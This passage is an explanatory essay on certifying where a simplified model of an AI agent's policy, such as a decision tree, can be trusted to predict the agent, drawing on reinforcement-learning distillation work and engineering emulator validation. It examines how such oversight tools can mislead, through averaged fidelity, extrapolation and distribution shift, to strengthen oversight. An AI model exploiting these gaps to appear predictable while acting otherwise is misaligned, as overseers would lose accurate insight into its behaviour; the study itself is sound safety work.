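# Certifying where a simplified model of an AI agent's policy can be trusted

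## Policies, their simplified models, and what a certificate claims

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly receives information about its surroundings, including the results of its earlier actions, and acts. Its *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probabilities of its possible actions, in each state. A *state* is everything the next action depends on, which includes the agent's current inputs and the contents of any memory it has. A thermostat's policy fits on one line, but many modern policies come from reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts a neural network by trial and error until the network's actions earn a high reward. Such a policy consists of thousands or millions of numbers that nobody can read as a rule.

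Researchers therefore often summarise a policy with a simpler model. A decision tree (a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the state), a short list of rules, a linear formula or a much smaller network can reproduce many of a policy's choices. Such a model is a *stand-in*, also called a surrogate, a proxy or a distilled policy, and the policy it summarises is the *original*. Engineers also build stand-ins, called *emulators*, for computer simulations that are too slow to run often. A common kind of emulator is a Gaussian process, which is a statistical model.

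The usual measure of a stand-in is its *fidelity*, the share of states, drawn from a stated distribution, in which it chooses the same action as the original. In *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues write this as the probability P(stand-in(X) = original(X)) for a random state X. They credit the definition to a 1995 paper by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle on extracting rules from neural networks.

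Fidelity is an average, so it doesn't show where the errors are. An overseer who relies on a simplified model needs a *region of trust*, a described set of states in which the model predicts the original policy within a stated tolerance. For an agent with a fixed set of actions, the tolerance can be a share of wrong predictions, possibly zero. For a policy that outputs a steering angle or a set of probabilities, it can be a distance between the two outputs. The description must let someone check whether a state is in the region without querying the original policy, so "all the states in which the simplified model is right" doesn't qualify. The *coverage* of a region is the share of relevant states that fall inside it. A *certificate* is a claim about a region of trust, together with the evidence for the claim and the conditions under which it holds.

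### Making a stand-in

*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general procedure. The original policy acts in its environment for a number of *runs*. A run is one whole sequence of states and actions, and its length in steps is the *horizon*. The procedure records each state and the action the policy chose there, then fits a tree, a formula or a small network to these pairs, just as one would fit any model to labelled examples.

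Behaviour cloning fits the simplified model once, to examples of the original policy's actions. These examples come only from states the original visits, so a simplified model that makes a mistake may reach states the examples don't cover. DAgger addresses this by letting the simplified model choose the actions in later rounds, while the original supplies the correct action for every state the simplified model reaches. Each round adds these examples to the earlier ones and fits the model again. Kohler and colleagues made roughly 40,000 simplified models for classic control problems, simulated robots and Atari games. DAgger's models earned more reward than behaviour cloning's on the control problems and simulated robots.

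The way the designer describes the state also affects how closely a simplified model matches the policy, sometimes greatly. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fitted decision trees to the policies of simulated drones that search a grid for targets and send each other messages. Trees that received the drones' 14 raw observations matched the original policies in 78.2% of cases. With 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target, the figure rose to 97.9%. The state description can also make a tree harder to understand. Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, compress the screen of an Atari game into 16 numbers before fitting a tree. None of these numbers has a plain meaning, so a reader can follow every branch of the tree without learning what the branches refer to in the game.

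However a simplified model is built, its fit depends on which states were chosen to query the policy. Prediction at states unlike those used to build or test the model is *extrapolation*, and a tree outputs a prediction for those states just as it does for any others.

### Why not just run the agent?

To find out what a policy does in a single, fully specified state, it is better to query the policy itself than a simplified model, because the policy's own answer is perfectly accurate. Anyone who can query the policy in 100,000 states to build a simplified model can also query it in that one state. Overseers want simplified models for other reasons.

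One use of a simplified model is to predict what an agent will do. The operator of a delivery robot, for example, may want to predict how it will act in heavy snow with a failing battery. Running the original policy on this case requires a complete state, including every sensor reading, and endlessly many states fit the description. Trials of the agent cover only a few of them. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, stress that trials alone cannot rule out failures that occur only under rare conditions. A simple rule gives a prediction for the whole class of states, but the prediction is useful only if the class lies inside a region of trust.

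People can also read a simplified model to understand the policy. Kohler and colleagues use the term *simulatability* for how well a person can follow the way a policy gets from a state to an action. They separate the effort of working out one action from the effort of reading the entire policy. A deep tree can make single actions easy to work out, since each follows only one path, and still be hard to read in full. Farooq and Iqbal's trees have about 1,800 branching points each, which no one will read from end to end. For auditing, they suggest extracting pieces of 8 to 15 branching points that lead to dangerous outcomes.

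The third reason is that it is far easier to prove properties of trees than of neural networks. The time needed to prove a property of a neural network rises steeply with the network's size, as Kohler and colleagues confirmed by timing a verification program on small networks. Farooq and Iqbal translated their tree into the input language of a model checker, a program that computes the probability of an event over all the runs a system can produce. They found that 16 of 18 desired properties held. The probability of a collision was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%.

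But that result is about the trees (strictly, about a probabilistic model built from them), while the networks control the drones. Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge this, and they checked the networks separately by simulating 10,000 runs, in which collisions occurred at a rate of 0.2%. The simulation is decent evidence, but it is statistical and does not provide the certainty of model checking. Applying a proof about a simplified model to the original policy requires a further claim about where the two agree.

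### Replacing the original and predicting it

None of this arises if the tree itself flies the drone. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, a method that extracts a tree from a network so that the tree can replace the network and its properties can be proved. A simplified model that replaces the original has to perform well but doesn't have to agree with it, whereas one that only predicts the original has to match its behavior, including its mistakes.

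Papers often don't distinguish between using a simplified model to replace a policy and using it to predict the policy, though a result that favors one use can count against the other. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares trees with their original policies by reward. On one version of LunarLander, a game in which the agent must land a small spacecraft, the tree averages 233 points and the original 149. The tree looks like a better replacement, but its higher score should worry an overseer who wants to use it to predict the agent, because a model that lands better than the agent is probably not doing what the agent does.

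Qian and colleagues also found, within one experiment, that the simplified model with higher fidelity earned less reward. For one LunarLander agent, a decision tree agreed with the original in 78.0% of states and a logistic regression (a formula that turns a weighted sum of features into probabilities) in 73.0%. The tree earned 45.6% of the original's reward and the regression 198.4%. They concluded that reward should be the primary measure and fidelity a secondary one. That ranking is sensible when the simplified model will replace the agent, but for oversight fidelity should come first. The earlier *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) reports a simplified model with 82.9% fidelity that played Ms. Pac-Man poorly and another with 54.7% fidelity that did better than its original at a different game.

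Some would not use a simplified model to predict a policy at all. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a simple model of a complicated one must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched perfectly, the complicated model would be unnecessary. If the simple model is wrong 10% of the time, a user who cannot tell which cases those are has no reason to trust any of its predictions. Rudin advises building a readable model from the start and deploying that.

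This advice is good when it can be followed, but that is not always possible. None of the simple models that Kohler and colleagues tried could solve Seaquest, an Atari game whose state has 180 dimensions even after a program has reduced the screen to a list of objects. The overseer is also often not the person who decides what to deploy. The argument about the 10% depends on the user not knowing where it lies, and a region of trust would supply that information.

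Rudin also points out that two models can give the same outputs for different reasons, which remains a problem even when a simplified model matches the policy everywhere in its region of trust. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. Because their model relied on race, they accused COMPAS of relying on race. Rudin objects that COMPAS may use only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. Similarly, an overseer can use a matching simplified model to predict a policy's actions without learning what the policy computes.

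### A robot and its charger

A small example makes the definitions concrete. A robot is at distance d from its charger, and its battery stands at b. Both run from 0 to 100, and all combinations are equally likely, so the states form a square with an even spread. The original goes to charge when

b < 20 + 0.3d,

so that the robot leaves earlier when it has further to travel. The stand-in drops the distance and predicts charging when b < 35.

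Each rule's boundary is a line across the square. One line rises from b = 20 at the charger to b = 50 at the far edge, and the other is flat at b = 35. They cross at d = 50. The simplified model is wrong for the states in the two wedges between the lines.

In the near wedge, where d is below 50, the stand-in predicts charging too early. At d = 10 and b = 30, for example, the original's threshold is 23, so the robot keeps working while the overseer expects it to head for the charger. In the far wedge, the stand-in predicts charging too late. At d = 90 and b = 40, the original's threshold is 47, so the robot heads for the charger while the overseer expects it to keep working. Each wedge is a triangle 50 long and 15 high at its open end, with an area of 375. Together they cover 750 of the square's 10,000 units, or 7.5%, so the fidelity is 92.5%.

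The 92.5% score should be compared with 65%, which a useless stand-in that always predicts "carry on" would get, because the original charges in 35% of the square. In an extreme case of this problem, one of Qian and colleagues' training methods produced agents that repeated a single action throughout both Atari games. Every stand-in matched those agents trivially, so Qian and colleagues rightly set the results aside as uninformative.

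The fidelity figure also applies to only one distribution of states. Suppose a new work schedule keeps the battery between 30 and 40. Neither rule has changed, but the wedges fill about 42% of that band, so fidelity falls to 58%. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the states on which a stand-in was tested and the states in which it is used. Published fidelity figures also differ in the states they cover. Dahlin and colleagues, working on a task with a two-dimensional state, compared the policies at every point of a 100-by-100 grid, which gives equal weight to states the agent might never enter. Farooq and Iqbal used held-out states from the drones' own runs. Both choices are defensible, but the first measures agreement across the whole grid and the second measures it on states the drones reached.

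### Three claims of rising strength

Someone who vouches for a stand-in could be claiming any of the following.

1. **The average claim.** Over a stated distribution of states, the stand-in is wrong at most some small share of the time.
2. **The regional claim.** Within a described region, the stand-in is wrong at most some small share of the time, and the claim comes with a stated confidence. A confidence of 95% means that the testing procedure, repeated on fresh samples, would certify a false claim at most one time in twenty.
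3. **The exact claim.** Within a described region, there is no state at all in which the stand-in and the original differ.

Formal verification aims to establish the exact claim. In Marzari and colleagues' formulation, a property fails on a region if even one state in the region violates it, so a verifier must either find such a state or show that none exists. In their example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead and limited sensor noise, and the policy must not choose "forward" for any reading within the noise limit. They contrast such formal guarantees with probabilistic ones, which bound how likely a violation is. An exact claim does not depend on how often each state occurs, so it still holds after a distribution shift as long as the agent stays inside the region. The average and regional claims are no longer guaranteed once those frequencies change.

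Fidelity supports only the average claim. A second, contrived stand-in for the charging robot copies the original's rule exactly up to d = 92.5 and gives the opposite answer beyond that. Like the "below 35" rule, it is wrong in 7.5% of the square, so its fidelity is also 92.5%. But beyond d = 92.5 it is always wrong, while the "below 35" rule is wrong there only about 14% of the time. Someone who knows only the fidelity cannot tell which stand-in they have.

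Average fidelity still puts an upper bound on the error rate in a region of interest. In the worst case all the errors fall inside the region, so the error rate there is at most (1 − fidelity) divided by the region's coverage. The states within 30 of the charger make up 30% of the square, so the bound for them is 7.5% / 0.3 = 25%. The "below 35" rule's true error rate there is 10.5%, which is well under the bound but higher than its 7.5% error rate over the whole square, so the stand-in is less accurate near the charger than it is on average. For any region that covers 7.5% of the square or less, the bound is 100% and gives no information, and emergencies usually fall in regions this small.

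Real errors do cluster. In Farooq and Iqbal's drones, the trees disagreed with the networks in 2.1% of states. Of those disagreements, 68% occurred in crowded states, with at least three other drones in radio range, and 7% with another drone within two cells. These are shares of the errors, so the error rate in crowded states depends on how common those states are. If they made up a tenth of all states, the trees would be wrong in about 14% of them; if they made up half, in about 3%.

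Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, prove a related result for models that predict the outcome of costly experiments in chemistry and materials science. A model's average accuracy can be arbitrarily close to perfect while the candidate it ranks first is the worst one available. This can happen because a search relies on the model at the top of its ranking, where accuracy elsewhere does not help. Overseers are in a similar position because they also consult a simplified model about particular states, often unusual ones.

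Even a claim about average agreement needs more than a count of matches on a set of examples. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) distinguishes fidelity on a given set of examples from *probabilistic fidelity*, the probability of agreement under the distribution the examples come from. The count only estimates this probability. Going from one to the other requires a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, with high probability over the sample, the true error is below a stated bound.

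Current studies mostly report only an overall fidelity score. Qian and Zhao give one score, averaged over 100 runs, for each combination of game, training method and type of stand-in. ReShap, the later paper, lays out its results the same way. Neither paper breaks the score down by kind of state. That is a fair choice for papers that set out to find a good replacement, but an overseer could not build a region of trust from the results.

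### What a certificate has to specify

A certificate for the charging robot might read: *Within 30 of the charger, the rule "charge when b is below 35" mispredicts the robot in at most 12% of states, with 95% confidence, provided that distance and battery are evenly spread over that region. Evidence: 5,000 fresh queries to the original. Coverage: 30% of all states.* This claim would be true but poor, because its error rate is higher than the stand-in's overall rate. A reader can see this from the stated tolerance and coverage. The certificate has to state coverage because a small enough region is always easy to certify. For example, a region of one tested state can have no errors.

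A certificate's conditions matter as much as its numbers. Farooq and Iqbal's results assume that the drones start at random positions spread evenly over the grid, and they warn that clustered starts, or starts near the boundary, could give different safety figures. Ma and Zhao treat trust in a model as a relationship between that model, a task and a deployment, which lapses when someone retrains the model or the inputs drift. A certificate for a stand-in depends on both the stand-in and the agent, so updating the agent voids it even if the stand-in hasn't changed.

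Ma and Zhao add the rule that a model's predictions may guide the choice of what to test next but may never count as test results. They construct a case in which a procedure that breaks this rule certifies the wrong answer with probability one, without making any real measurements, because it counts the model's predictions as evidence for the model. For a simplified model of a policy, the rule means that every test result behind a certificate must come from the original policy.

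## How engineers validate emulators

Engineers who use emulators in place of slow simulators face much the same problem as an overseer with a simplified policy, because an emulator gives an answer for every input and some of those answers are wrong. Their most common emulator, the Gaussian process, attaches an error estimate to each prediction. Statisticians have developed tests that check both the predictions and the error estimates against new runs of the simulator.

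### How a Gaussian process makes a prediction

A Gaussian process starts from a guess about a function and updates the guess as values of the function come in. It is one of many emulation methods. Rumsey, Gibson and colleagues (2025) note in *All Emulators are Wrong, Many are Useful, and Some are More Useful* that these methods remain hard to compare.

Before any run, the modeller chooses a mean function m(x), which is the best guess of the simulator's output at input x, and a variance σ², which expresses how far the output may stray from that guess. The modeller also needs a rule for how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. Bastos and O'Hagan, in *Diagnostics for Gaussian Process Emulators* (2009), use

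C(x, x′) = exp(−((x − x′)/ψ)²).

ψ is the *correlation length*. Outputs at inputs a distance ψ apart have a correlation of 0.37, which falls to 0.02 at twice that distance. A simulator with several inputs has a separate ψ for each, and the squared terms add up inside the exponential.

The modeller then runs the simulator at n inputs and records the outputs y. The central assumption is that the outputs at any set of inputs jointly follow a normal distribution. The standard rules for normal distributions then give a mean and a variance for the output at any new input x:

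m\*(x) = m(x) + t(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ (y − m)

V\*(x) = σ² (1 − t(x)ᵀ A⁻¹ t(x))

Here t(x) lists the correlations between the new input and each of the n runs, A is the table of correlations among the runs, and y − m lists the difference between each run's output and the original guess. The prediction is the original guess plus a weighted sum of these differences. Once σ² and ψ are fixed, the variance depends only on the runs' inputs, not their outputs.

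Suppose a slow simulator computes a motor's temperature at a given load. The modeller guesses 50 degrees at every load, with a standard deviation of 10 (so σ² = 100), and sets ψ = 2. Two runs give 54 degrees at load 1 and 60 degrees at load 3. At load 2 the correlation with each run is 0.78, and the formula gives each run a weight of 0.57. The prediction is 50 + 0.57 × 4 + 0.57 × 10 = 58 degrees, with a standard deviation of 3.4.

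At load 6 the same formulas give 51 degrees with a standard deviation of 9.9. This is almost exactly the modeller's initial guess, because the two runs are too far away to affect the prediction much. The wider error bar is a simple warning of extrapolation. But the prediction is poor if the temperature keeps rising with load, as the two runs suggest, so modellers usually build a trend into the mean function and estimate its slope from the runs.

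The emulator returns the simulator's output with zero variance for any input the simulator has already run. The US National Research Council considers this an advantage over ordinary regression in its chapter *Emulation, Reduced-Order Modeling, and Forward Propagation* (2012), because running a deterministic simulator again on the same input would give the same output.

An emulator's error bars are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold. Modellers estimate the trend, σ² and ψ from the same few runs, and they commonly treat the estimate of ψ as if it were the true value. More fundamentally, a computer program is not a random draw from a Gaussian process, as Al-Taweel (2018) points out in *Diagnostics and Simulation-Based Methods for Validating Gaussian Process Emulators*. A 95% interval from an emulator therefore expresses what the modeller should believe if the assumptions fit,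 and modellers still need to test whether 95% of the simulator's outputs fall inside such intervals.

### Testing the emulator on new runs

The emulator reproduces its training runs perfectly, so those runs can't test it. Bastos and O'Hagan use *validation runs*, which are new runs of the simulator that played no part in building the emulator. For each one they compute the standardised error,

(simulator's output − m\*(x)) / √V\*(x).

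If the emulator is sound, the standardised error roughly follows a standard normal distribution, and an absolute value above 2 is a warning. If the motor simulator returned 66 degrees at load 2, the standardised error would be 8 / 3.4, or about 2.4. One such value among many validation runs isn't alarming, because about one in twenty will exceed 2 by chance. Bastos and O'Hagan suggest running the simulator at a few nearby inputs to see whether the problem is local.

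Several large errors are more informative, because their pattern can suggest which assumption is wrong. Large errors of the same sign in one part of the input space suggest a wrong mean function. If the large errors are mostly close to training runs, the correlation length is probably too long, which gives each run too much influence on its neighbours. Surprisingly small errors close to training runs suggest that it is too short. Large errors with no visible pattern may just mean that σ² is too small. Bastos and O'Hagan warn against interpreting these signs mechanically, since the emulator's parts all interact.

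Looking at errors one at a time can also miss a failure. Nearby inputs should have similar errors, so an emulator that is too high at one point and too low right beside it is suspect even if neither error is large. The *Mahalanobis distance* takes account of this. With e for the list of validation errors and V for the emulator's table of their variances and covariances, it is

D = eᵀ V⁻¹ e,

and its expected value is the number of validation runs. Take two validation points whose errors should have a correlation of 0.9. If the standardised errors are +1.5 and +1.5, the distance is 2.4, close to the expected 2. If they are +1.5 and −1.5, the distance is 45. A simple sum of squares gives 4.5 in both cases.

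Bastos and O'Hagan show the difference between checking an emulator's errors individually and checking them together, using an artificial simulator with two inputs, each between 0 and 1. They trained an emulator on 20 runs and tested it on 25 more. Individually, the errors looked fine. Of the 25 outputs, 23 fell inside their 95% intervals, and the sum of squared errors was 24.4, close to the expected 25. But the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for correlations between the errors, was 70.4, well above its expected value of 25 with a standard deviation of 12.4.

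To find the cause, Bastos and O'Hagan transformed the errors into uncorrelated ones, each still tied to a single validation point. Two stood out, both at points where the first input was below 0.2. The simulator changes very fast in that region, and the training runs had barely covered it. They then added the validation runs and five extra runs to the training data and rebuilt the emulator. The estimated correlation length for the first input fell from 0.24 to 0.18, which confirmed that the first estimate had been too high. On a new set of 30 validation runs, the distance was 51 against an expected 30, which was still too high but a much smaller conflict than before.

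The strip covers a fifth of the input space, and the first emulator would probably have passed validation if the points had happened to miss it. Bastos and O'Hagan therefore require the validation points to cover the whole region where the emulator is meant to be used. This rule is demanding for AI agents. If the overseer wants predictions about a failing sensor, the validation states must include failing sensors, so held-out states from the agent's ordinary runs are not enough.

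Coverage also depends on the number of runs. If an emulator is bad in 5% of the input space, 25 validation points placed at random will all miss that part 28% of the time. A clean set of diagnostics means only that nobody found a conflict. It has no stated error rate, so on its own it supports none of the three claims a certificate can make.

### When the original is random

Many simulators use random numbers and give a different output each time they run on the same input. Policies can be random too. An emulator for such a program has to predict both the average output at each input and the spread around it, and errors in one can hide errors in the other.

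*Diagnostics for Stochastic Emulators* (Baker, Challenor and Eames, 2019) gives an example of an emulator that passes the standard diagnostics but predicts the simulator's average output badly. The simulator's average output follows a wavy curve, with noise that grows with the input. An emulator trained on 30 runs fitted the waves as noise, so it predicted an almost straight line with a wide spread. Its 95% interval for the average missed the true value 45% of the time. It still passed all the standard diagnostics on 20 validation runs, including the Mahalanobis distance, because the exaggerated spread made every individual output look plausible.

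To fix this, Baker and colleagues run the simulator more than once at the same input. Averaging r runs divides the noise variance by r, so the sample average tests the predicted average more precisely than any single run, and the spread among the repeats tests the predicted spread. With the same total of 20 runs, they tested 10 inputs twice each. Two of the 10 averages now had standardised errors beyond 2, and 8 of the 10 sample variances fell below the median that the emulator predicted, where about 5 should have, which revealed both faults. Repeats leave fewer distinct inputs to test, so Baker and colleagues add them mainly where noise would otherwise be much larger than the emulator's uncertainty about the average, and they recommend a minimum number of distinct inputs.

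They also tested the method on EnergyPlus, a program that simulates the energy use of buildings, using a simple hospital and randomly drawn weather. They trained the first emulator on 150 runs. Among 100 validation runs at 43 distinct designs, one average had a standardised error of 5.05, and the pattern of errors pointed to designs with thin wall insulation. They suspected the emulator had again treated a sharp change in the average as noise. After they added the validation runs and 100 further runs to the training data, only one average had a standardised error above 2, and only slightly.

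A simplified policy can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent always charges in half of its states and never in the other half, and the simplified policy predicts a 50% probability of charging in every state. With one query per state, the simplified policy looks perfectly calibrated. Querying one state ten times reveals the error, because ten identical actions would have only a 1 in 512 chance if the simplified policy were right. If the overseer can read the action probabilities from the policy network, one query per state is enough.

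### Validated for which use

Engineers check a computational model through *verification*, which tests whether the program solves its equations correctly, and *validation*, which tests whether they were the correct equations to solve (*Credibility Evidence for Computational Patient Models*). Roy and Oberkampf (2011), in *A comprehensive framework for verification, validation, and uncertainty quantification in scientific computing*, place numerical errors and programming mistakes under verification and reserve validation for comparison with experimental measurements.

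The distinction between verification and validation also applies to a simplified policy. If someone translates a decision tree into the input language of a model checker, checking the translation is verification, and comparing the tree's predictions with the policy's actions is validation. Validation is easier than in physics because the policy is a program that anyone with access can query, and its outputs have no measurement error. The emulator tests of Bastos and O'Hagan have the same advantage, but they compare an emulator only with its simulator and don't test whether the simulator matches the world. Overseers face a similar problem when they test an agent on simulated camera images and then deploy it with real ones.

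A common definition, which *Validation and Trustworthiness of Multiscale Models of Cardiac Electrophysiology* traces to the US Department of Defense, makes validation relative to the "intended uses of the model". The National Research Council therefore concludes in *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) that nobody can justify simply declaring a model "validated". A proper statement has to give the quantity the model predicts, the accuracy, and the *domain of applicability*, meaning the conditions under which the predictions and their stated uncertainties are reliable. These requirements are nearly the same as a certificate's tolerance, region and conditions.

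The Council illustrates the difficulty with falling balls. Experimenters time a basketball, a baseball and a bowling ball dropped from heights of up to 60 metres, and use the times to tune a model with gravity and air resistance. They then want to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 metres, though they have tested neither a softball nor that height. The softball's size and density lie between those of the tested balls, which is some reason to trust the model at lower heights. But it may differ in ways the model leaves out, such as surface smoothness. A cautious analyst would limit the domain of applicability to the three balls and the heights tested, while a bolder one would include any ball of intermediate size and density. The Council had no formula for choosing between them and called the question unsolved.

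An overseer can wrongly trust a simplified model of a policy in an untested state because that state lies between tested states on every feature the model includes. The state may still differ from the tested ones in something the model omits, such as the agent's memory of an earlier instruction.

Roy and Oberkampf distinguish the *validation domain*, where experiments exist, from the *application domain*, where people will use the model. The application domain is often larger. To estimate uncertainty at an untested condition, they propose measuring the disagreement between model and experiment at every tested condition, fitting a trend to these measurements, and extending the trend to the new condition. They set the uncertainty due to the model's form to the trend's value there (or zero, if that value is negative) plus a margin for the scatter around the trend. If the trend gives 3 degrees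 and the margin is 4, this uncertainty is 7 degrees.

This is more honest than ignoring the gap, which Roy and Oberkampf say used to be common practice, but it assumes that disagreement changes gradually as conditions move away from the tests. They also say that one has to give up on assessing accuracy beyond the tested conditions. The trend could be badly wrong for a policy that switches to a different behavior outside the tested states.

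How much evidence a model needs depends on the stakes of the decision it informs. Under V&V 40, a standard for medical-device models published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers in 2018, the developer first states the question the model should help answer and the model's *context of use*, which is its role in answering that question. The developer then assesses the *model risk*, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the harm a wrong decision could do. Higher risk calls for more rigorous checks. The standard grades that rigour on 23 factors, according to *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices*. Some of these factors concern applicability, which is how closely the validation tests match the context of use.

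The same model can need stronger evidence in one role than in another. *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* considers two uses of a model of the metal plates that fix broken ribs. In one, the simulation alone has to justify a design change. In the other, it has much less influence because it supplements physical tests, on which the decision mainly rests. Similarly, a simplified policy needs stronger evidence when it is the only ground for letting a robot work near people than when it helps engineers decide which trials to run next.

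The US Food and Drug Administration extended this approach in *Assessing the credibility of computational modeling and simulation in medical device submissions* (2023). Pathmanathan (2024), who presented the guidance for the agency, lists nine steps. Before running the tests, the developer plans what evidence to collect and argues that it will be sufficient. The question must also be narrow. A developer can ask whether a device will resist fatigue fracture under the worst expected load, but "Is the device safe?" is too broad. An overseer could likewise replace "Is this tree a good model of the robot?" with "Within 30 of the charger, does the tree predict when the robot will leave to charge?"

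But the guidance covers models built from first principles, such as the laws of physics, and excludes standalone statistical and machine-learning models, so it does not cover a decision tree fitted to a policy's actions. This distinction makes sense because, as the National Research Council observes, corrections to a model generally hold over a broader domain when they have a physical motivation. For example, air resistance works the same way at 100 metres as at 60, so there is some reason to trust a model that includes it at 100. There is no comparable reason to trust a fitted tree outside the states it was fitted to.

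### Error bounds from the governing equations

*Certified reduced-basis methods* produce emulators with a guaranteed bound on their error at a new input, and computing the bound doesn't require running the simulator there. These methods apply when the simulator solves known equations, such as those for heat flow or the bending of a beam.

A reduced-basis model is one kind of *reduced-order model*. The National Research Council explains that these models work because a simulator with a huge number of unknowns often produces solutions that stay close to a much smaller family of solutions. The modeller runs the full simulator a few times, builds a small set of basis solutions from the results, and projects the equations onto combinations of that set. The reduced equations are quick to solve for a new input because they have few unknowns.

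The certificate comes from putting the reduced solution back into the full equations. Write the full problem as Au = f, where u is the unknown solution, and call the reduced solution v. The *residual* r = f − Av measures how badly v fails the equations. Since f = Au, the residual equals A(u − v). Suppose one also knows a number α > 0 such that multiplying any vector by A gives a vector at least α times as long. Then

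length of (u − v) ≤ (length of r) / α.

The right-hand side doesn't contain the unknown solution u. For example, take the equations 4p + q = 1 and p + 3q = 2, and restrict the reduced model to solutions with p = 0. Projection keeps the second equation, which gives q = 0.667. The left side of the first equation is then 0.667 instead of 1, so the residual has length 0.333. For these equations α is 2.38, so the error is at most 0.333 / 2.38 = 0.14. The exact solution is p = 0.091 and q = 0.636, so the true error is 0.096, which is within the bound.

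In real applications, most of the work goes into finding a valid α for every input of interest. The bound is also relative to the simulator, so it doesn't cover the simulator's own errors. Within those limits, it is an exact guarantee about each individual prediction, and an overseer would very much like the same guarantee for policies.

Residual-based validation doesn't carry over to an AI agent's policy, because a trained network isn't the solution of a known equation. The only equation the agent's action satisfies is "action = policy(state)", and computing the residual of that equation requires running the policy, which the method was meant to avoid.

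Under the Bellman equation in reinforcement learning, the value of a state under the best possible policy equals the highest achievable sum of the immediate reward and the expected (usually discounted) value of the next state. The residual measures how far a set of value estimates is from satisfying this equation. A small residual shows that the estimates are close to the best policy's values, but the overseer wants to predict the policy that training actually produced. Guarantees about a trained network have to come from analysing the network's computations, as formal verification does.

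### Cheap queries, sudden jumps and many inputs

Engineers use emulators when the original model takes too much computation to run often. Many learned policies, however, are small networks that can run thousands of times a second. An overseer who can construct states from the application domain can therefore test the simplified model against the policy on those states, instead of extrapolating a trend in the errors.

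Plentiful data also weakens an objection to validating an emulator by training it on one part of the data and testing it on the rest. *A Framework for Strategic Discovery of Credible Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Singh, Farrell-Maupin and Faghihi, 2024) argues that this usual practice is inadequate for neural-network emulators, partly because its guarantees hold only for large samples and physical simulations yield small ones. With a policy, a sample of 100,000 states may take very little compute, but it is hard to produce states that resemble the ones the agent will meet.

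As training runs accumulate, the emulator's error bars shrink, so even a trivial mismatch can produce a large standardised error. Bastos and O'Hagan accept that an emulator may be good enough even if it fails a diagnostic in this way. The National Research Council makes a similar point about tests of whether a model's error is exactly zero. These tests reject even a very useful model when there is enough data, and pass a bad one when there is too little. The Council recommends estimating the size of the error and comparing it with a stated tolerance. This is clearly the better approach for overseers, because a stand-in doesn't need to be perfect and a certificate states a tolerance anyway.

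A more serious problem is that the Gaussian process described above assumes the output varies about equally smoothly everywhere, a property statisticians call *stationarity*. A policy with a fixed set of actions is instead constant over large areas and then jumps. At a distance of 10, for example, the charging robot heads for the charger when the battery is below 23. We can code "charge" as 1 and "carry on" as 0, and fit a Gaussian process with a prior mean of 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5 and a correlation length of 20. Two queries, at battery levels 20 and 30, return 1 and 0. At level 24, the emulator predicts 0.61 with a standard deviation of 0.04, but the robot's actual choice is 0, more than 14 standard deviations away.

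The error bar is so small because it depends on where the queries were, not on the jump between them. A shorter correlation length would widen it, but would also widen the error bars everywhere else, even where the robot's decision never changes. Bastos and O'Hagan describe the same trade-off for simulators whose output changes faster in some parts of the input space than in others. Their second example, a model of how plant canopies reflect light, had a milder form of this problem. The output shifted and became more variable once one input passed 700, and the first emulator's 95% intervals contained only 80 of 100 validation outputs. They fixed this by changing the mean function, taking the logarithm of the output and adding 50 training runs. They also mention the treed Gaussian process, which would suit policies better because it can treat different parts of the input space differently.

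Another option is to emulate the scores behind the action, which are smoother than the action itself. A network that chooses among actions usually computes a score for each and picks the highest. The scores change continuously with the state, and only the final choice introduces a jump. For the charging robot, the difference between the two scores can be 20 + 0.3d − b, a linear function that a Gaussian process with a linear trend can learn from a handful of queries. Real networks have scores that bend sharply, so the stationarity assumption can still fail, and the method requires access to the scores. But it concentrates the uncertainty about the action near states where two actions have almost equal scores.

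Even when queries take little compute, the number of inputs limits how thoroughly they can cover the input space. The simulators in these studies had between one and five inputs, few enough for a few dozen well-spread runs to give a fair picture of the space. The drones in Farooq and Iqbal's study have 14 raw observations. Testing ten values of each in every combination would take 10¹⁴ queries, or about three years at a million per second. Gaussian processes also become hard to compute with large numbers of runs, as the National Research Council pointed out in 2012.

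Random sampling scales much better because the precision of an estimated error rate depends on the number of sampled states, not the number of dimensions. With 10,000 random states, engineers can estimate a 5% error rate to within about half a percentage point, whether the state has 2 dimensions or 200. The estimate is still only an average over the distribution the states were drawn from.

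## How to tell that a stand-in is extrapolating

An error rate measured on sampled states is a poor guide to the stand-in's accuracy on a state unlike any of them. Before relying on a prediction, an overseer can check how closely the new state resembles the states used to build and test the stand-in. The overseer has to do this without querying the original, so the check usually compares only the states' descriptions. Engineers, statisticians and chemists use several such checks, and each misses some kinds of extrapolation.

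### Ranges, hulls, distances and densities

The simplest check stores the lowest and highest recorded values of each variable and flags any state with a value outside those limits. This check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. Ash, Lancaster and Gotwalt (2022), in *A Method for Controlling Extrapolation when Visualizing and Optimizing the Prediction Profiles*, fitted a linear model to the records of diabetes patients and had a program search for the inputs with the highest predicted disease progression. The program kept every variable within its recorded range but returned a patient with high LDL cholesterol and low total cholesterol, which is impossible because total cholesterol includes LDL.

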